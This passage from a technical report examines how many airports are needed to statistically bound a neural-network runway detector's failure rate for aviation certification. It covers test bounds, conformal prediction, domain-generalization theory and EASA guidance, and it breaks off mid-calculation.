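A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end. With one failure among the three invented airports, the interval for the failure rate runs from 0.8% to 91%. With 6 failures among 130 airports, it runs from 1.7% to 9.8%.

These calculations assume that the developer chose K beforehand. Suppose a developer plans to test 59 airports, finds that one fails, and then tests 34 more to reach the 93 that the table requires with one failure. This gives the network two chances to pass, so if π is 5%, its overall probability of passing is 7.5% rather than 5%.

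Repairing the network requires even more airports. After a failure, the team will want to study the failing airport and retrain. They must then test the new network, and the old test airports are no longer unseen if they influenced the repair. A team aiming for a 5% bound should therefore expect to use at least 59 new airports for each attempt.

### Errors in judging each airport

The bounds so far assume that the developer knows for certain which airports are failing. In practice, the developer judges each airport from a limited number of approaches, so a failing airport can pass by luck. This adds a second source of error, which more frames from the same approaches would barely reduce.

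Suppose an airport counts as failing if the network fails on more than 10% of approaches there. The developer flies b independent approaches to each airport and passes it only if all of them succeed. A failing airport then passes with probability at most 0.9^b, so a random airport fails the test with probability at least π(1 − 0.9^b). If all K airports pass, this probability is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/K), which gives

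π ≤ (1 − 0.05^(1/K)) / (1 − 0.9^b).

For 130 airports that all pass, the bound depends on b as follows.

| Approaches per airport (b) | Total approaches | Upper bound on π |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 22.8% |
| 2 | 260 | 12.0% |
| 4 | 520 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 1,300 | 3.5% |
| 29 | 3,770 | 2.4% |

The last row is almost as good as perfect knowledge. But if a developer can afford only 1,300 approaches, flying one at each of 1,300 airports would give a bound of 2.3%, compared with 3.5% for ten at each of 130. Reaching a new airport costs much more than flying another approach at the same one, though, so the best plan is probably somewhere in between.

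The rule can also flag airports where the network is not truly failing. If a network fails on 1% of approaches at every airport, about one in ten airports would be flagged after ten approaches each. The developer can allow a few failed approaches per airport by replacing 0.9^b with the matching binomial probability, but keeping the bound equally tight then takes more approaches.

*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) studies the same quantity in general terms, as the share of domains on which a predictor's loss reaches a fixed threshold. Its main results assume unlimited data from each domain, which a runway developer with two or four approaches per airport can't do. An appendix covers how many examples each domain needs.

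### Bounding the average failure rate

A developer may instead want to bound μ, the average failure rate across all airports in the target population. Let p̂ be the average of the K observed airport rates. Verdict errors do not matter here, because each observed rate is correct on average even if it comes from a single randomly chosen approach.

The simplest bound is Hoeffding's inequality, which Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state in a convenient form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

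μ ≤ p̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2K)).

At 95% confidence, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 150 airports, and a margin of 5 points requires 600. With the 130 airports in one half of LARD 2.0, the margin is 10.7 points. A developer who mistakenly used the number of frames in that half, about 55,000, would report a margin of 0.5 points.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that every rate lies between 0 and 1. It has to allow for a network that works perfectly at half of all airports and not at all at the others, even if the observed rates are all close to 2%. Bennett's inequality gives a smaller margin when the variance is small, but it requires the true variance, which the developer does not know. Maurer and Pontil proved an empirical Bernstein bound that uses the sample variance V of the observed rates instead:

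μ ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ) / K) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(K − 1)).

The last term doesn't depend on the variance, so it remains even if every observed rate is the same. It accounts for rare bad airports that the sample missed, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/K, faster than Hoeffding's margin.

| Margin at 95% confidence | Airports by Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein, rates vary by 10 points | Empirical Bernstein, rates vary by 2 points |
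|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 | 117 | 93 |
| 5 points | 600 | 261 | 188 |
| 1 point | 14,979 | 2,109 | 1,037 |

In the last two columns, "vary by" refers to the standard deviation of the observed rates. The saving is large only for tight margins. With fewer than 52 airports, the empirical Bernstein bound is always worse than Hoeffding's, and with 14 its last term alone is 66 points.

Newer bounds are somewhat tighter. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) shows that the margin in Maurer and Pontil's 95% bound is about 11% larger than necessary in large samples, and gives a sharper version. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) derives intervals from the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the mean. These intervals adapt to both low variance and asymmetry, and were narrower than the alternatives in the paper's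 examples.

A cruder method can give a tighter bound than empirical Bernstein when failures are rare. The developer picks one frame at random from each of the K airports and counts how many of these frames fail. Each fails with probability μ, independently of the others, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies to μ. If 130 airports have an average observed rate of 2%, the developer would expect two or three failures and an upper bound of about 5% or 6%. The empirical Bernstein bound would be about 9% even if the rates varied by only 2 points. But the cruder method's bound depends on which frames the developer picks, so the developer should fix the random seed in advance.

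If no frame fails at any airport, every random pick gives the same result and the upper bound on μ is 1 − 0.05^(1/K), which is also the zero-failure bound on π.

A bound on the average failure rate only weakly constrains the rates at individual airports. If an airport counts as failing when its rate is above 10%, and π is the share of airports that are failing, then the average rate μ is at least 0.10π, so π is at most 10μ. An average below 5% therefore shows only that no more than half of all airports are failing.

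### Conformal prediction and runway boxes

Conformal prediction offers a different kind of guarantee. Instead of measuring how often a detector is wrong, it enlarges the detector's output until the output contains the truth with a chosen probability. The usual version needs a trained detector and a separate calibration set of n labelled frames:

1. For each calibration frame, find the smallest margin in pixels that would make the predicted box contain the whole runway. This is the frame's score.
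2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the tolerated miss rate.
3. Enlarge every future box by that margin.

With 99 calibration frames and α = 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest score. If the new frame is exchangeable with the calibration frames, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the enlarged box contains the runway. This holds for any distribution of errors.

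Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues tried this on the original LARD dataset in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. They calibrated a separate margin for each of the box's four sides at a miss rate of α/4, so that the chance of missing on at least one side would be at most α. They tested two detectors, each with margins in pixels and with margins proportional to box size.

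With α set to 30%, the enlarged boxes contained the runway in 74% to 77% of cases, a little above the target of 70%. The average margin was between 7 and 12 pixels per side. Enlarging the boxes raised the detectors' scores from about 1 to between 53 and 57 out of 100 on a stricter version of average precision, which counts a detection only if the box contains the entire runway. The detectors had already scored 97 and 98 on the ordinary version, so nearly all of their original boxes were in the right place but cut off a small piece of the runway.

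The guarantee from Zouzou and colleagues applies to a new image exchangeable with the calibration images. They acknowledge that calibration must match test conditions, but they do not report using separate airports for calibration and evaluation. Their results therefore support the method for images like those in the test set, but do not establish coverage at a new airport.

### Why calibration on frames fails at a new airport

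As an extreme example, suppose every frame at an airport needs the same margin, but the margin differs between airports. A developer calibrates on 3,240 frames from three airports with α = 1%. The margin at position 3,209 in the sorted list comes from the airport with the largest margin, so the developer enlarges every box by that amount. A fourth airport drawn at random has a one in four chance of needing a larger margin, in which case the enlarged boxes fail on every frame there. Average coverage over new airports is therefore 75% instead of the intended 99%. With 14 calibration airports, it would be 93%.

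Real frames also vary within an airport, which makes the shortfall smaller. But Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, explain that the standard argument no longer applies once any group contributes more than one observation. Frames from the same calibration airport tend to resemble each other more than they resemble a frame from a new airport, so the new frame is not exchangeable with them. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that calibration on data pooled from several sites is valid only for the mixture of those sites, so coverage can be too low at an individual site, even one in the calibration set.

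Dunn and colleagues' simplest remedy is to draw one observation at random from each group. For runways, the developer would keep one score from each of K calibration airports. These K scores are exchangeable with a score from a new randomly drawn airport, so the usual guarantee holds. However, the position (1 − α)(K + 1) can't be greater than K, which requires

α ≥ 1/(K + 1).

Below that limit, only an infinite margin has a guarantee, so the box becomes the entire image. With 14 calibration airports, the lowest miss rate the developer can guarantee is 6.7%, and with 130 it is 0.8%. Guaranteeing 1% requires 99 airports, and 0.1% requires 999. If the developer calibrates each side separately at α/4, as Zouzou and colleagues did, a 1% guarantee requires 399 airports. Using the largest of the four margins as a single score reduces this to 99.

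### Methods that use every frame

Keeping one frame per airport discards most of the data and makes the margin depend on which frames are drawn. Dunn and colleagues also tried averaging the groups' score distributions with equal weight. This gave the smallest prediction sets in their simulations, but coverage was too low in one set of simulations with about 35 groups or fewer, and it is guaranteed only as the number of groups goes to infinity. When a guarantee matters, they recommend repeated subsampling, which draws one observation per group many times and combines the results.

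*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) presents a method, hierarchical conformal prediction, that uses all the observations directly. The method gives each of the K calibration groups a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its scores, and gives the remaining 1/(K + 1) to an infinite score that stands in for the new group. The margin is the value below which a share 1 − α of the total weight lies. In a simulation with ten calibration groups and a target of 80%, this method covered 85.5% of new observations, while averaging the distributions covered 76.6%. Because of the infinite score, the limit of 1/(K + 1) still applies, however many frames each airport supplies.

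Both methods guarantee coverage for one frame from a new airport, averaged over all the airports it might come from. A 95% guarantee could therefore mean that 5% of frames miss at every airport, or that every frame misses at one airport in twenty. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, separate the two. Their method guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that the enlarged boxes will contain the runway in at least a share 1 − α of the frames from a new airport. It works as follows:

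1. At each calibration airport, find the margin that would cover a share 1 − α of its frames, with a small correction for the number of frames.
2. Sort these K margins and use the one in position (1 − δ)(K + 1), rounded up.

The bound only requires the airports to be exchangeable. Frames from the same airport can depend on each other, as they do in video of an approach. For δ = 5%, the developer needs at least 19 calibration airports, and with exactly 19 would use the largest of their margins.

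The conformal guarantee needs only 19 airports, while bounding π at 5% needs 59, because the guarantee's 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. Both calculations concern the share of failing airports, if a failing airport is one where more than a share α of the boxes miss. With 19 airports whose margins the developer knows exactly, the share of airports that need more than the largest of those margins is 5% on average, but it exceeds 5% in about 38% of calibration sets (0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38). With 59 airports, it exceeds 5% in fewer than one set in twenty. A regulator who will see only one calibration set therefore has good reason to ask for 59.

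Duchi and colleagues also show that a guarantee for each particular new environment is impossible without further assumptions. They suggest using limited data from the new environment to adjust the size of the prediction sets. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends Lee and colleagues' method to use a few initial observations from the new group. An airline opening a new route could collect these on its first approaches to the new airport.

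Mallick and colleagues assume that the number of observations in a group is unrelated to how the group behaves. A team that flew extra approaches to airports where the network performed poorly would violate this assumption. Mallick and colleagues also assume that observations within a group are independent once the group is known, but consecutive frames of a descent are not.

### Aviation targets and the limits of testing

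Under certification guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. This rate can't be compared directly with π, which is a share of airports, but bounding π at one in a billion would take three billion airports, so the difference in units hardly matters.

The world has roughly 40,000 airfields, of which about 4,000 have scheduled flights. Even a perfect result at 40,000 randomly drawn airports would give a bound of about 0.0075%, or 75,000 times one in a billion. (A finite list allows a tighter bound when the sample covers much of it, but by then few airports are still unseen.)

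The same difficulty arises with other life-critical software, as NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the zero-failure formula, showing a failure rate below one in a billion per hour with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for 10,000 machines running at once. An airport test is more constrained, because a company can buy more machines but cannot build thousands of representative airports.

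Butler and Finelli also considered ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers find and fix faults, but they concluded that this would still take too much testing. Another is to combine several separately written programs, so that the system fails only if they all fail together. The combined failure probability is the product of the individual ones only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low rates.

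A runway network would usually be part of a larger system, so its own target could be much less strict. Suppose a landing becomes dangerous only if the main guidance is unavailable (1 in 10,000 landings), the network gives a wrong position (1 in 1,000) and a separate check misses the error (1 in 100). These made-up rates multiply to one in a billion. Bounding the network's average failure rate at 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 randomly drawn airports, with one randomly chosen approach tested at each and no failures. This is at least conceivable in simulation, although it is more than ten times the number of airports in LARD 2.0.

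The multiplication again requires the three events to be independent, which is doubtful because they may all depend on the airport. The Daedalean network was overconfident on excluded runways, and one of the system's checks relied on the same confidence estimate. If all the wrong positions occur at airports where the check misses half of them instead of one in a hundred, the risk is 50 times higher than the multiplication gives. Tests that measure the network and the check separately, each averaged over all airports, would not reveal this. The developer has to count how often both fail on the same approach, and that count is subject to the same limits on K.

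## How many training airports learning theory asks for

Bounds on π from test airports do not depend on the network's complexity. Passing at 59 unseen airports limits π to 5%, with 95% confidence, whether the network has ten parameters or ten million. Passing at 59 training airports is much weaker evidence, because the developer chose the network for its performance at those airports.

### Why choosing a network takes more airports

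Suppose a developer has M candidate networks and keeps one that passes at all K training airports. A network that fails at 5% or more of the target population passes at K random airports with probability at most 0.95^K. The probability that at least one of M such networks passes is at most M times as large, so the developer can bound π at 5% with 95% confidence if

M · 0.95^K ≤ 0.05.

| Candidate networks (M) | Training airports needed |
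|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 194 |
| 1,000,000 | 328 |
| Every setting of 2.25 million parameters | About 970 million |

The last row assumes 32 bits per parameter, which allows 2^72,000,000 different networks. Each of the four networks in the Daedalean ensemble was about as large as the network in that row. By the same calculation, the 95 training airports in the Airbus study would be enough for a choice among only six networks.

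The last row is far too pessimistic, because many of those settings behave almost identically and training would never reach most of them. Theorists therefore replace the count M with measures of how many patterns of success and failure the networks can produce.

### The two-level model

Most of this theory uses a model that Blanchard, Lee and Scott proposed in 2011 in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. They wanted software to pick out lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, in a new patient's blood sample after learning from samples that an expert had already sorted. Cells differ from patient to patient, much as frames differ from airport to airport. For runways, the model has two steps:

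1. Draw K airports independently from μ, a distribution over domains. Each airport a has its own distribution P_a of images and correct answers.
2. Draw m frames independently from each P_a.

The quantity of interest is the average error at a new airport drawn from μ,

L(f) = E_{P∼μ} E_{(x,y)∼P} [ℓ(f(x), y)],

where f is the network, x an image, y the correct answer and ℓ the loss.

Blanchard and colleagues trained on 1,000 cells from each of 10 patients and tested on 25 others. A classifier that pooled the training cells had an error rate of 1.41% on the training data and 2.32% on the new patients. Their method also used the new patient's unlabelled cells before classifying them, which lowered the error on new patients only slightly, to 2.29%. A runway system could do something similar only if it had images of the new airport before its first landing there.

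The second step of the model does not fit video, whose consecutive frames are not independent.

### A bound with separate terms for airports and frames

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, proved a bound for this model. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ every network f in the class satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + [2R_Km + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2Km))] + [2R_K + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2K))].

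L̂(f) is the average error on the training data. The terms in the first bracket shrink as the total number of frames grows, and those in the second shrink only as the number of airports grows.

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random noise. To calculate it, one gives each example a random sign, +1 or −1, finds the network whose losses best match the signs, and averages the match over many random sets of signs. R_K uses one example from each airport. If for every pattern of signs the class contains a network that matches it, R is 1/2 and the term 2R alone is 1, the largest possible error.

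The table gives the two square-root terms at 95% confidence, leaving out complexity. It treats all 200,000 Daedalean frames as training data.

| Training set | Airports | Frames | Airport term | Frame term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daedalean | 14 | 200,000 | 1.19 | 0.010 |
| Airbus | 95 | 6,730 | 0.46 | 0.054 |
| Half of LARD 2.0 | about 130 | about 55,000 | 0.39 | 0.019 |

With 14 airports, the airport term alone is 1.19, and because this exceeds 1, the bound is uninformative. Another 200,000 frames from the same airports would lower the frame term to 0.007 but would not change the airport term. Lowering the airport term to 0.05 would take about 7,900 airports. For comparison, Hoeffding's inequality gave a total margin of 0.107 with 130 test airports.

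A network with millions of parameters can almost certainly learn to succeed or fail on any chosen subset of 130 images, so the complexity term 2R_K would be close to 1 for the LARD 2.0 half. The total would then exceed 1 even if the training error were zero.

A better proof might improve the constants, but extra frames could not replace extra airports. Even with unlimited frames, a network could reach zero training error by recognizing its K training airports from their surroundings and memorizing where each runway lies, and it could still fail at every other airport.

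Li and colleagues use their bound mainly as a guide to training. The extra complexity term appears only when the model must work on new domains, so they recommend simpler models for that goal than for new data from known domains. They also recommend testing on left-out domains to choose how much to simplify. Their experiments with linear models supported this, contrary to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results with whole networks. A bound too loose to certify anything may still correctly indicate that a simpler network is better, but a developer cannot use it to work out how much simpler the network should be.

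The bound concerns average error, and Li and colleagues also show how to get from there to individual airports. With probability at least 1 − κ, a randomly drawn airport has an error of at most

L + √((1 − κ)/κ · V),

where V is the variance of the error between airports. In the earlier invented population, where the failure rate is 30.5% at one airport in twenty and 2% on average, the standard deviation is 6.5 points. With κ = 5% the formula then gives 30.5%, exactly the rate at the failing airports. The inequality is therefore as tight as it can be without more information, but a developer would first need good bounds on both the average and the variance.

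### Counting frames instead of airports

EASA described *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, its first joint report with Daedalean, as a first major step in defining "learning assurance", its process for justifying confidence in a trained network. The project made assumptions for one use case, and EASA planned to generalize the guidance afterwards. The independence assumption does not carry over easily to a claim about new airports. Daedalean's later calculation with the FAA, described earlier, used the number of frames as the sample size in the bound.

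A bound that counts only frames has no airport term. For the 14 airports, its remaining sampling term would be 0.010 instead of 1.19, but that figure treats all 200,000 frames as independent, which they are not.

Counting frames instead of airports does not solve the complexity problem either. If we again count every setting of 2.25 million parameters, Hoeffding's inequality requires about ten billion independent frames to keep the true error within 5 percentage points of the training error. A frame-based bound looks tight only when the developer applies it to a fixed network and new test data, and even then the developer should count airports.

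### The domain shattering dimension

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) bounds a classifier's domain error rather than its average error. The domain error is the share of domains on which the classifier's error exceeds a threshold τ. If the domains are airports and τ is the threshold for a failing airport, the domain error is π.

The domain shattering dimension, d, is a measure of complexity that depends on both the networks and the airports. It is the size of the largest set of airports that a class of networks can shatter. The class shatters a set if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some network in the class has an error below τ − α at every airport in one group and above τ at every airport in the other. Either group may be empty, and α is a safety margin.

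Suppose τ is 10%, α is 5%, and there are two airports and four networks:

| Network | Error at airport A | Error at airport B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 2% | 15% |
| 3 | 20% | 3% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% |

The four networks produce all four combinations of passing and failing, so they shatter the pair and d is 2. We can't tell from a network's passing at A whether it passes at B. If we remove network 3, every network that passes at B also passes at A, and d falls to 1. d also falls to 1 if network 3's error at A is 8%, because that is neither a pass (below 5%) nor a fail (above 10%).

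The main theorem uses a training rule that selects the network with the lowest error at its worst training airport. It assumes that some network in the class has an error of at most τ − α − 2ε at every airport in the population, where ε is the accuracy with which the developer knows each error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the selected network then satisfies

π ≤ C · (d ln²K + ln(1/δ)) / K,

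where C is a constant that Dwork and colleagues do not specify. Apart from the logarithm, π shrinks in proportion to 1/K, as in a test where every airport passes. Without C, the formula cannot give an exact number of airports.

Their proof that d is also a lower limit shows that, for a slightly enlarged set of domains and a somewhat stricter threshold, no training method can guarantee a π below d/(16K) in every case. With 130 training airports (K = 130), no method can therefore guarantee a π of 5% or less if d is more than 104.

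Nobody knows d for a runway network, and Dwork and colleagues say it is generally hard to compute. They prove that it is at most a constant times V ln(1/α), where V is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks, V is usually at least about as large as the number of parameters. If d were 2.25 million, a π of 5% would require 45 million airports, even with C set to 1 and the logarithms left out.

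However, d can be much smaller if the airports are alike. If every airport closely resembles one of 20 representatives, d is at most 20. Two airports closely resemble each other if any network with an error below τ at either one has the same error at both to within α/2. This has to hold for networks that memorize scenery as well as for those that use the markings, so two airports with identical paint but different surroundings would probably not qualify. A network given only the cropped runway has less scenery to memorize, so its d may be smaller.

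Dwork and colleagues also give a reason not to train on pooled data. One of their two example classifiers has an error of 30% on every domain, and the other has no errors on half the domains and 50% on the rest. Training on pooled data selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%. If an error above 35% counts as failure, the second classifier fails on half of the domains and the first on none. Choosing the network with the lowest error on its worst airport avoids this mistake, but a single airport with wrong runway coordinates can then determine the choice.

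### Newer bounds and their assumptions

The theorem from Dwork and colleagues takes accurate error rates at each training airport for granted. In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026), Zheng asks how many examples per domain this requires. In this report's symbols, the answer is

m ≥ 2 ln(1/δ)/(ε²K) + κV/(εc).

Here ε is the tolerated difference in average training error from the best possible classifier for each domain, c describes how clearly the data separate right answers from wrong ones, and κ grows slowly with m. The formula assumes two possible labels, a loss between 0 and 1, and independent examples within each domain. More airports reduce the number of frames needed from each, but never below the second term.

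Zheng illustrates the formula with ε = 5%, 99% confidence, c = 0.2 and κV = 1, which gives 363 frames per airport for 14 airports and 128 for 130. Both figures are too low even with these values, because the formula omits a positive term. Solving the underlying inequality exactly gives about 712 frames per airport for 14 airports. A κV of 1 is also far from realistic for a neural network. If V were 2.25 million and κ were 1, the minimum would be 225 million frames per airport.

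That requirement only concerns performance on the training domains. For new domains, Zheng adds a term based on the average distance between training and target domains, and acknowledges that a developer cannot change it during training. The distance is greatest when two domains never produce the same image, which is essentially true of airports with recognizable surroundings. The added term would then be about 4.7, while the loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound would be useless no matter how many airports or frames were used. Zheng reports no experiments.

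In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) add two assumptions about the features a network extracts from its images. The same features must imply the same correct answer in every domain, and the feature space must have positive curvature. Their airport term is then proportional to √((C − 1)/K), where C measures how far the features of a single domain can differ from the average over all domains.

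If 1,000 equally common airports had features that never overlapped, C would be 1,000 and the term would be proportional to √(999/K), so the developer would need a K comparable to the whole population to make it small. The term is small otherwise only if the network has already learned features that look alike at every airport, which is what the developer is trying to establish.

Wang and colleagues tested the predicted effect of K on three image datasets. They trained on one, two, three and six domains and measured the difference between the error on a new domain and the training error. The difference usually shrank as they added domains. In a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the difference fluctuated without a clear trend when photographs were the new domain. In another dataset, the effect was weaker than elsewhere when clip art was the new domain.

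They suggest that the photographs may resemble one of the training domains. Alternatively, their pretrained network may have already learned from photographs. In any case, three of the six domains were blends of the other three, so we can infer little from the results about going from 20 airports to 80. The difference between training error and error on the new domain can also shrink because training error rises, rather than because error on the new domain falls.

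Generating domains is one way to raise K, the number of training domains. *Beyond Finite Data* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to invent new settings for objects and an image generator to draw them. Adding these images raised average accuracy on new domains by 2.9 points over ordinary training, and the paper reports that accuracy kept rising with the number of invented domains. However, its bound has an extra term for the largest difference, over all networks in the class, between average error on invented domains and average error on real ones. Generating more domains does not reduce that term, and measuring it for runways would require real airports.

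### Measuring a learning curve

None of these bounds gives a usable number of training airports, but a developer can measure how much additional airports help:

1. Set aside the final test airports and do not use them for the curve.
2. Choose another 50 airports at random for validation.
3. Draw 80 training airports at random from the rest, then take random subsets of 40, 20 and 10.
4. Train one network on each group, with the same total number of frames, the same settings and the same number of training steps.
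5. Plot the average failure rate at the 50 validation airports against the number of training airports.
6. Repeat with other random groups to see how much the result depends on which airports they contain.

Keeping the total number of frames fixed separates the effect of more airports from the effect of more frames. In LARD 2.0, ten airports supply about 4,200 frames, so matching that total with 80 airports would allow only about 53 frames per airport. The invented results below use 8,000 frames in total.

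| Training airports | Frames per airport | Failure rate at validation airports |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800 | 16.0% |
| 20 | 400 | 11.0% |
| 40 | 200 | 8.0% |
| 80 | 100 | 6.2% |

Each doubling of the number of training airports brings 60% of the previous doubling's improvement. If that pattern continued, the failure rate would be about 5.1% with 160 airports and would eventually level off at 3.5%. But this prediction comes from a three-parameter curve fitted to four data points. If the change at individual airports has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the standard error of the average change over 50 airports is 1.1 percentage points, as large as the improvement predicted for the next doubling.

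The curve may flatten early because the largest group of airports has the fewest frames per airport. To test this, the developer should also train on all 80 airports with 800 frames each. If that network does much better, too few frames per airport were limiting performance. Otherwise, the remaining failures may come from worn markings, wrong labels or the network's design, and the images from the worst airports should show which.

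A second curve, for training airports picked for variety, would also be useful. A 2026 paper by Zheng and Teng, which Zheng summarizes, concludes that a few very different training domains can be enough. Its analysis assumes that the domains overlap, so its conclusion still needs to be tested on airports.

### Dividing airports between training and testing

More training airports should lower the true π, and more test airports let the developer prove a given bound despite a few failures. Suppose a developer has 150 randomly drawn airports and wants to claim with 95% confidence that π is at most 5%. The table assumes that after training on K airports, the true π is either 1/K or 1/(2K), and that the developer judges every test airport correctly.

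| Training airports | Test airports | Failing airports allowed | Chance of success, π = 1/K | Chance of success, π = 1/(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 59 | 0 | 52% | 72% |
| 57 | 93 | 1 | 51% | 80% |
| 26 | 124 | 2 | 14% | 57% |

If the network learns slowly from new airports, the first two splits are about equally good. If it learns faster, it is worth giving up 34 training airports to allow one failure in the test. Testing at 124 airports leaves too few for training in both cases. The learning curve helps show which column is closer to the truth, but 50 validation airports give only a rough estimate of π, because a single failing airport changes it by two percentage points. The validation airports also come out of the training share, unless the developer returns them to training once the curve is finished.

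Only the test airports need to be a random sample, so the developer can add easy-to-reach airports to the training set and keep more of the randomly drawn airports for testing.

Bounding π at 1% requires at least 299 test airports, twice as many as this developer has, so no split can support that claim. With 60 airports, a 5% claim would leave only one for training. A 10% claim would need 29 test airports and leave 31 for training, and the learning curve can show whether 31 are enough to train a network that would pass.

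## Wording the claim and reviewing someone else's

After the test, the developer has to state the result as a claim, and a reviewer has to decide whether the test supports it. European guidance covers part of what the claim needs, but the developer still has to choose the sampling unit.

### What EASA's guidance asks for

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, lists objectives for companies seeking approval and suggests ways to meet them. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but may refer to it in individual certification projects. These objectives matter most for a claim about new airports:

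- DA-04: state the requirements for the data, including how representative they must be and how independent the training, validation and test sets must be of each other.
- DM-06 and DM-07: divide the data into those three sets and verify that they meet the requirements.
- LM-04 and LM-14: provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" and check them on the test data.

EASA describes representative data as sampled independently from the space of possible inputs, according to the right distribution. Read strictly, this rules out counting 540 frames of one descent as 540 samples. However, the suggested check on independence between data sets only requires that the test set share no data points with the training and validation sets, so a random split by frame would pass.

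EASA suggests judging whether data are complete by dividing the operating conditions into boxes, such as a range of distances at a certain time of day, and counting the data points in each. One airport could fill every box, so a developer should also count the distinct airports in each. EASA recognizes that such parameters may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background.

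The example bound under LM-04 depends on the size of the data set, and the developer must decide whether that means the number of frames or of airports. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks. In the meantime, it suggests bounds that come from a large test set and don't depend on the network's complexity. The bounds on π from test airports are of this type.

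### The visual landing example

The concept paper applies its objectives to Daedalean's landing system. In this example, the inputs are images from a particular camera on an aircraft flying over "a given region of the world". The listed operating parameters are altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance, time of day, weather, brightness and contrast, none of which describes the airport.

EASA says that the data split takes runways and landings into account, for instance to stop a test set from "containing only runways that have been trained on". This goes further than the general objectives, but because of the word "only", a test set with nine runways from the training data and one new runway would comply. The new runway could also be at a training airport.

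For the generalization bound, the example refers to the Daedalean team's report for the FAA, which calculated its bound from the number of frames. The example also describes a test set that independent people create and keep from the developers, but the FAA project never collected a final test set. The example therefore shows how to organize the work, but it does not provide a completed test at unseen airports.

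### Rules and standards in late 2026

EASA is turning its guidance into formal rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* gives the terms of reference for the task. In November 2025 the agency published a first notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it says proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. An EASA (2026) paper for a conference that September does not list a second notice among the agency's recent work.

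In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal adds other AI techniques and covers operations with no human present.

The industry standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write aviation standards, are preparing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The target for a companion document on use cases is June 2027.

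Neither the objectives in Issue 2 nor the landing example names the airport as the unit of independence. The public announcements of the newer texts describe their scope and timetable but not how to count samples. A developer who counts airports is therefore applying a general requirement for independent data to runway perception, and should explain that choice in the application.

### Testing every airport on a list

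A claim that the developer tested every airport on an approved list needs the least inference. Because the test covers the whole list, there is no sampling error between airports, and the remaining uncertainty is about the verdict at each one.

Suppose the developer still counts an airport as failing if at least 10% of approaches there fail, and flies 29 independent approaches to each of 300 airports. The chance of seeing no failures in 29 approaches to a failing airport is less than 5%. If no approach fails at any airport, the developer can say with 95% confidence that no airport on the list is failing, because even one failing airport would probably have produced at least one failed approach.

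In practice, the developer would probably drop any airport with a failed approach and ask for approval of the rest. If 40 of the 300 airports were failing, with rates just above 10%, about two of them would stay on the list by luck. The developer would need 83 clean approaches at each airport to keep the chance of any failing airport staying on the list below 5%, however many of the 300 were failing.

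Airports also change. An operator may repaint a runway or build a taxiway beside it that looks like another runway. The list therefore needs a date for each test and a rule for when to repeat it.

### Testing part of a fixed list

If the developer has tested only some of the airports on the list, the claim about the rest is an inference. The usual bounds assume an unlimited population, but the list is finite, so each airport tested leaves one fewer unknown.

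Let N be the number of airports on the list, K the number drawn at random and tested, and D the number that are failing. The test finds no failing airport only if all D are among the N − K that the developer left out. The first has a chance of (N − K)/N of being left out, the second then has a chance of (N − K − 1)/(N − 1), and so on, so

P(no failures found) = ∏ᵢ₌₀^(D−1) (N − K − i)/(N − i).

Suppose the developer draws 150 of 300 airports and all of them pass. With four failing airports on the list, the chance of this result is

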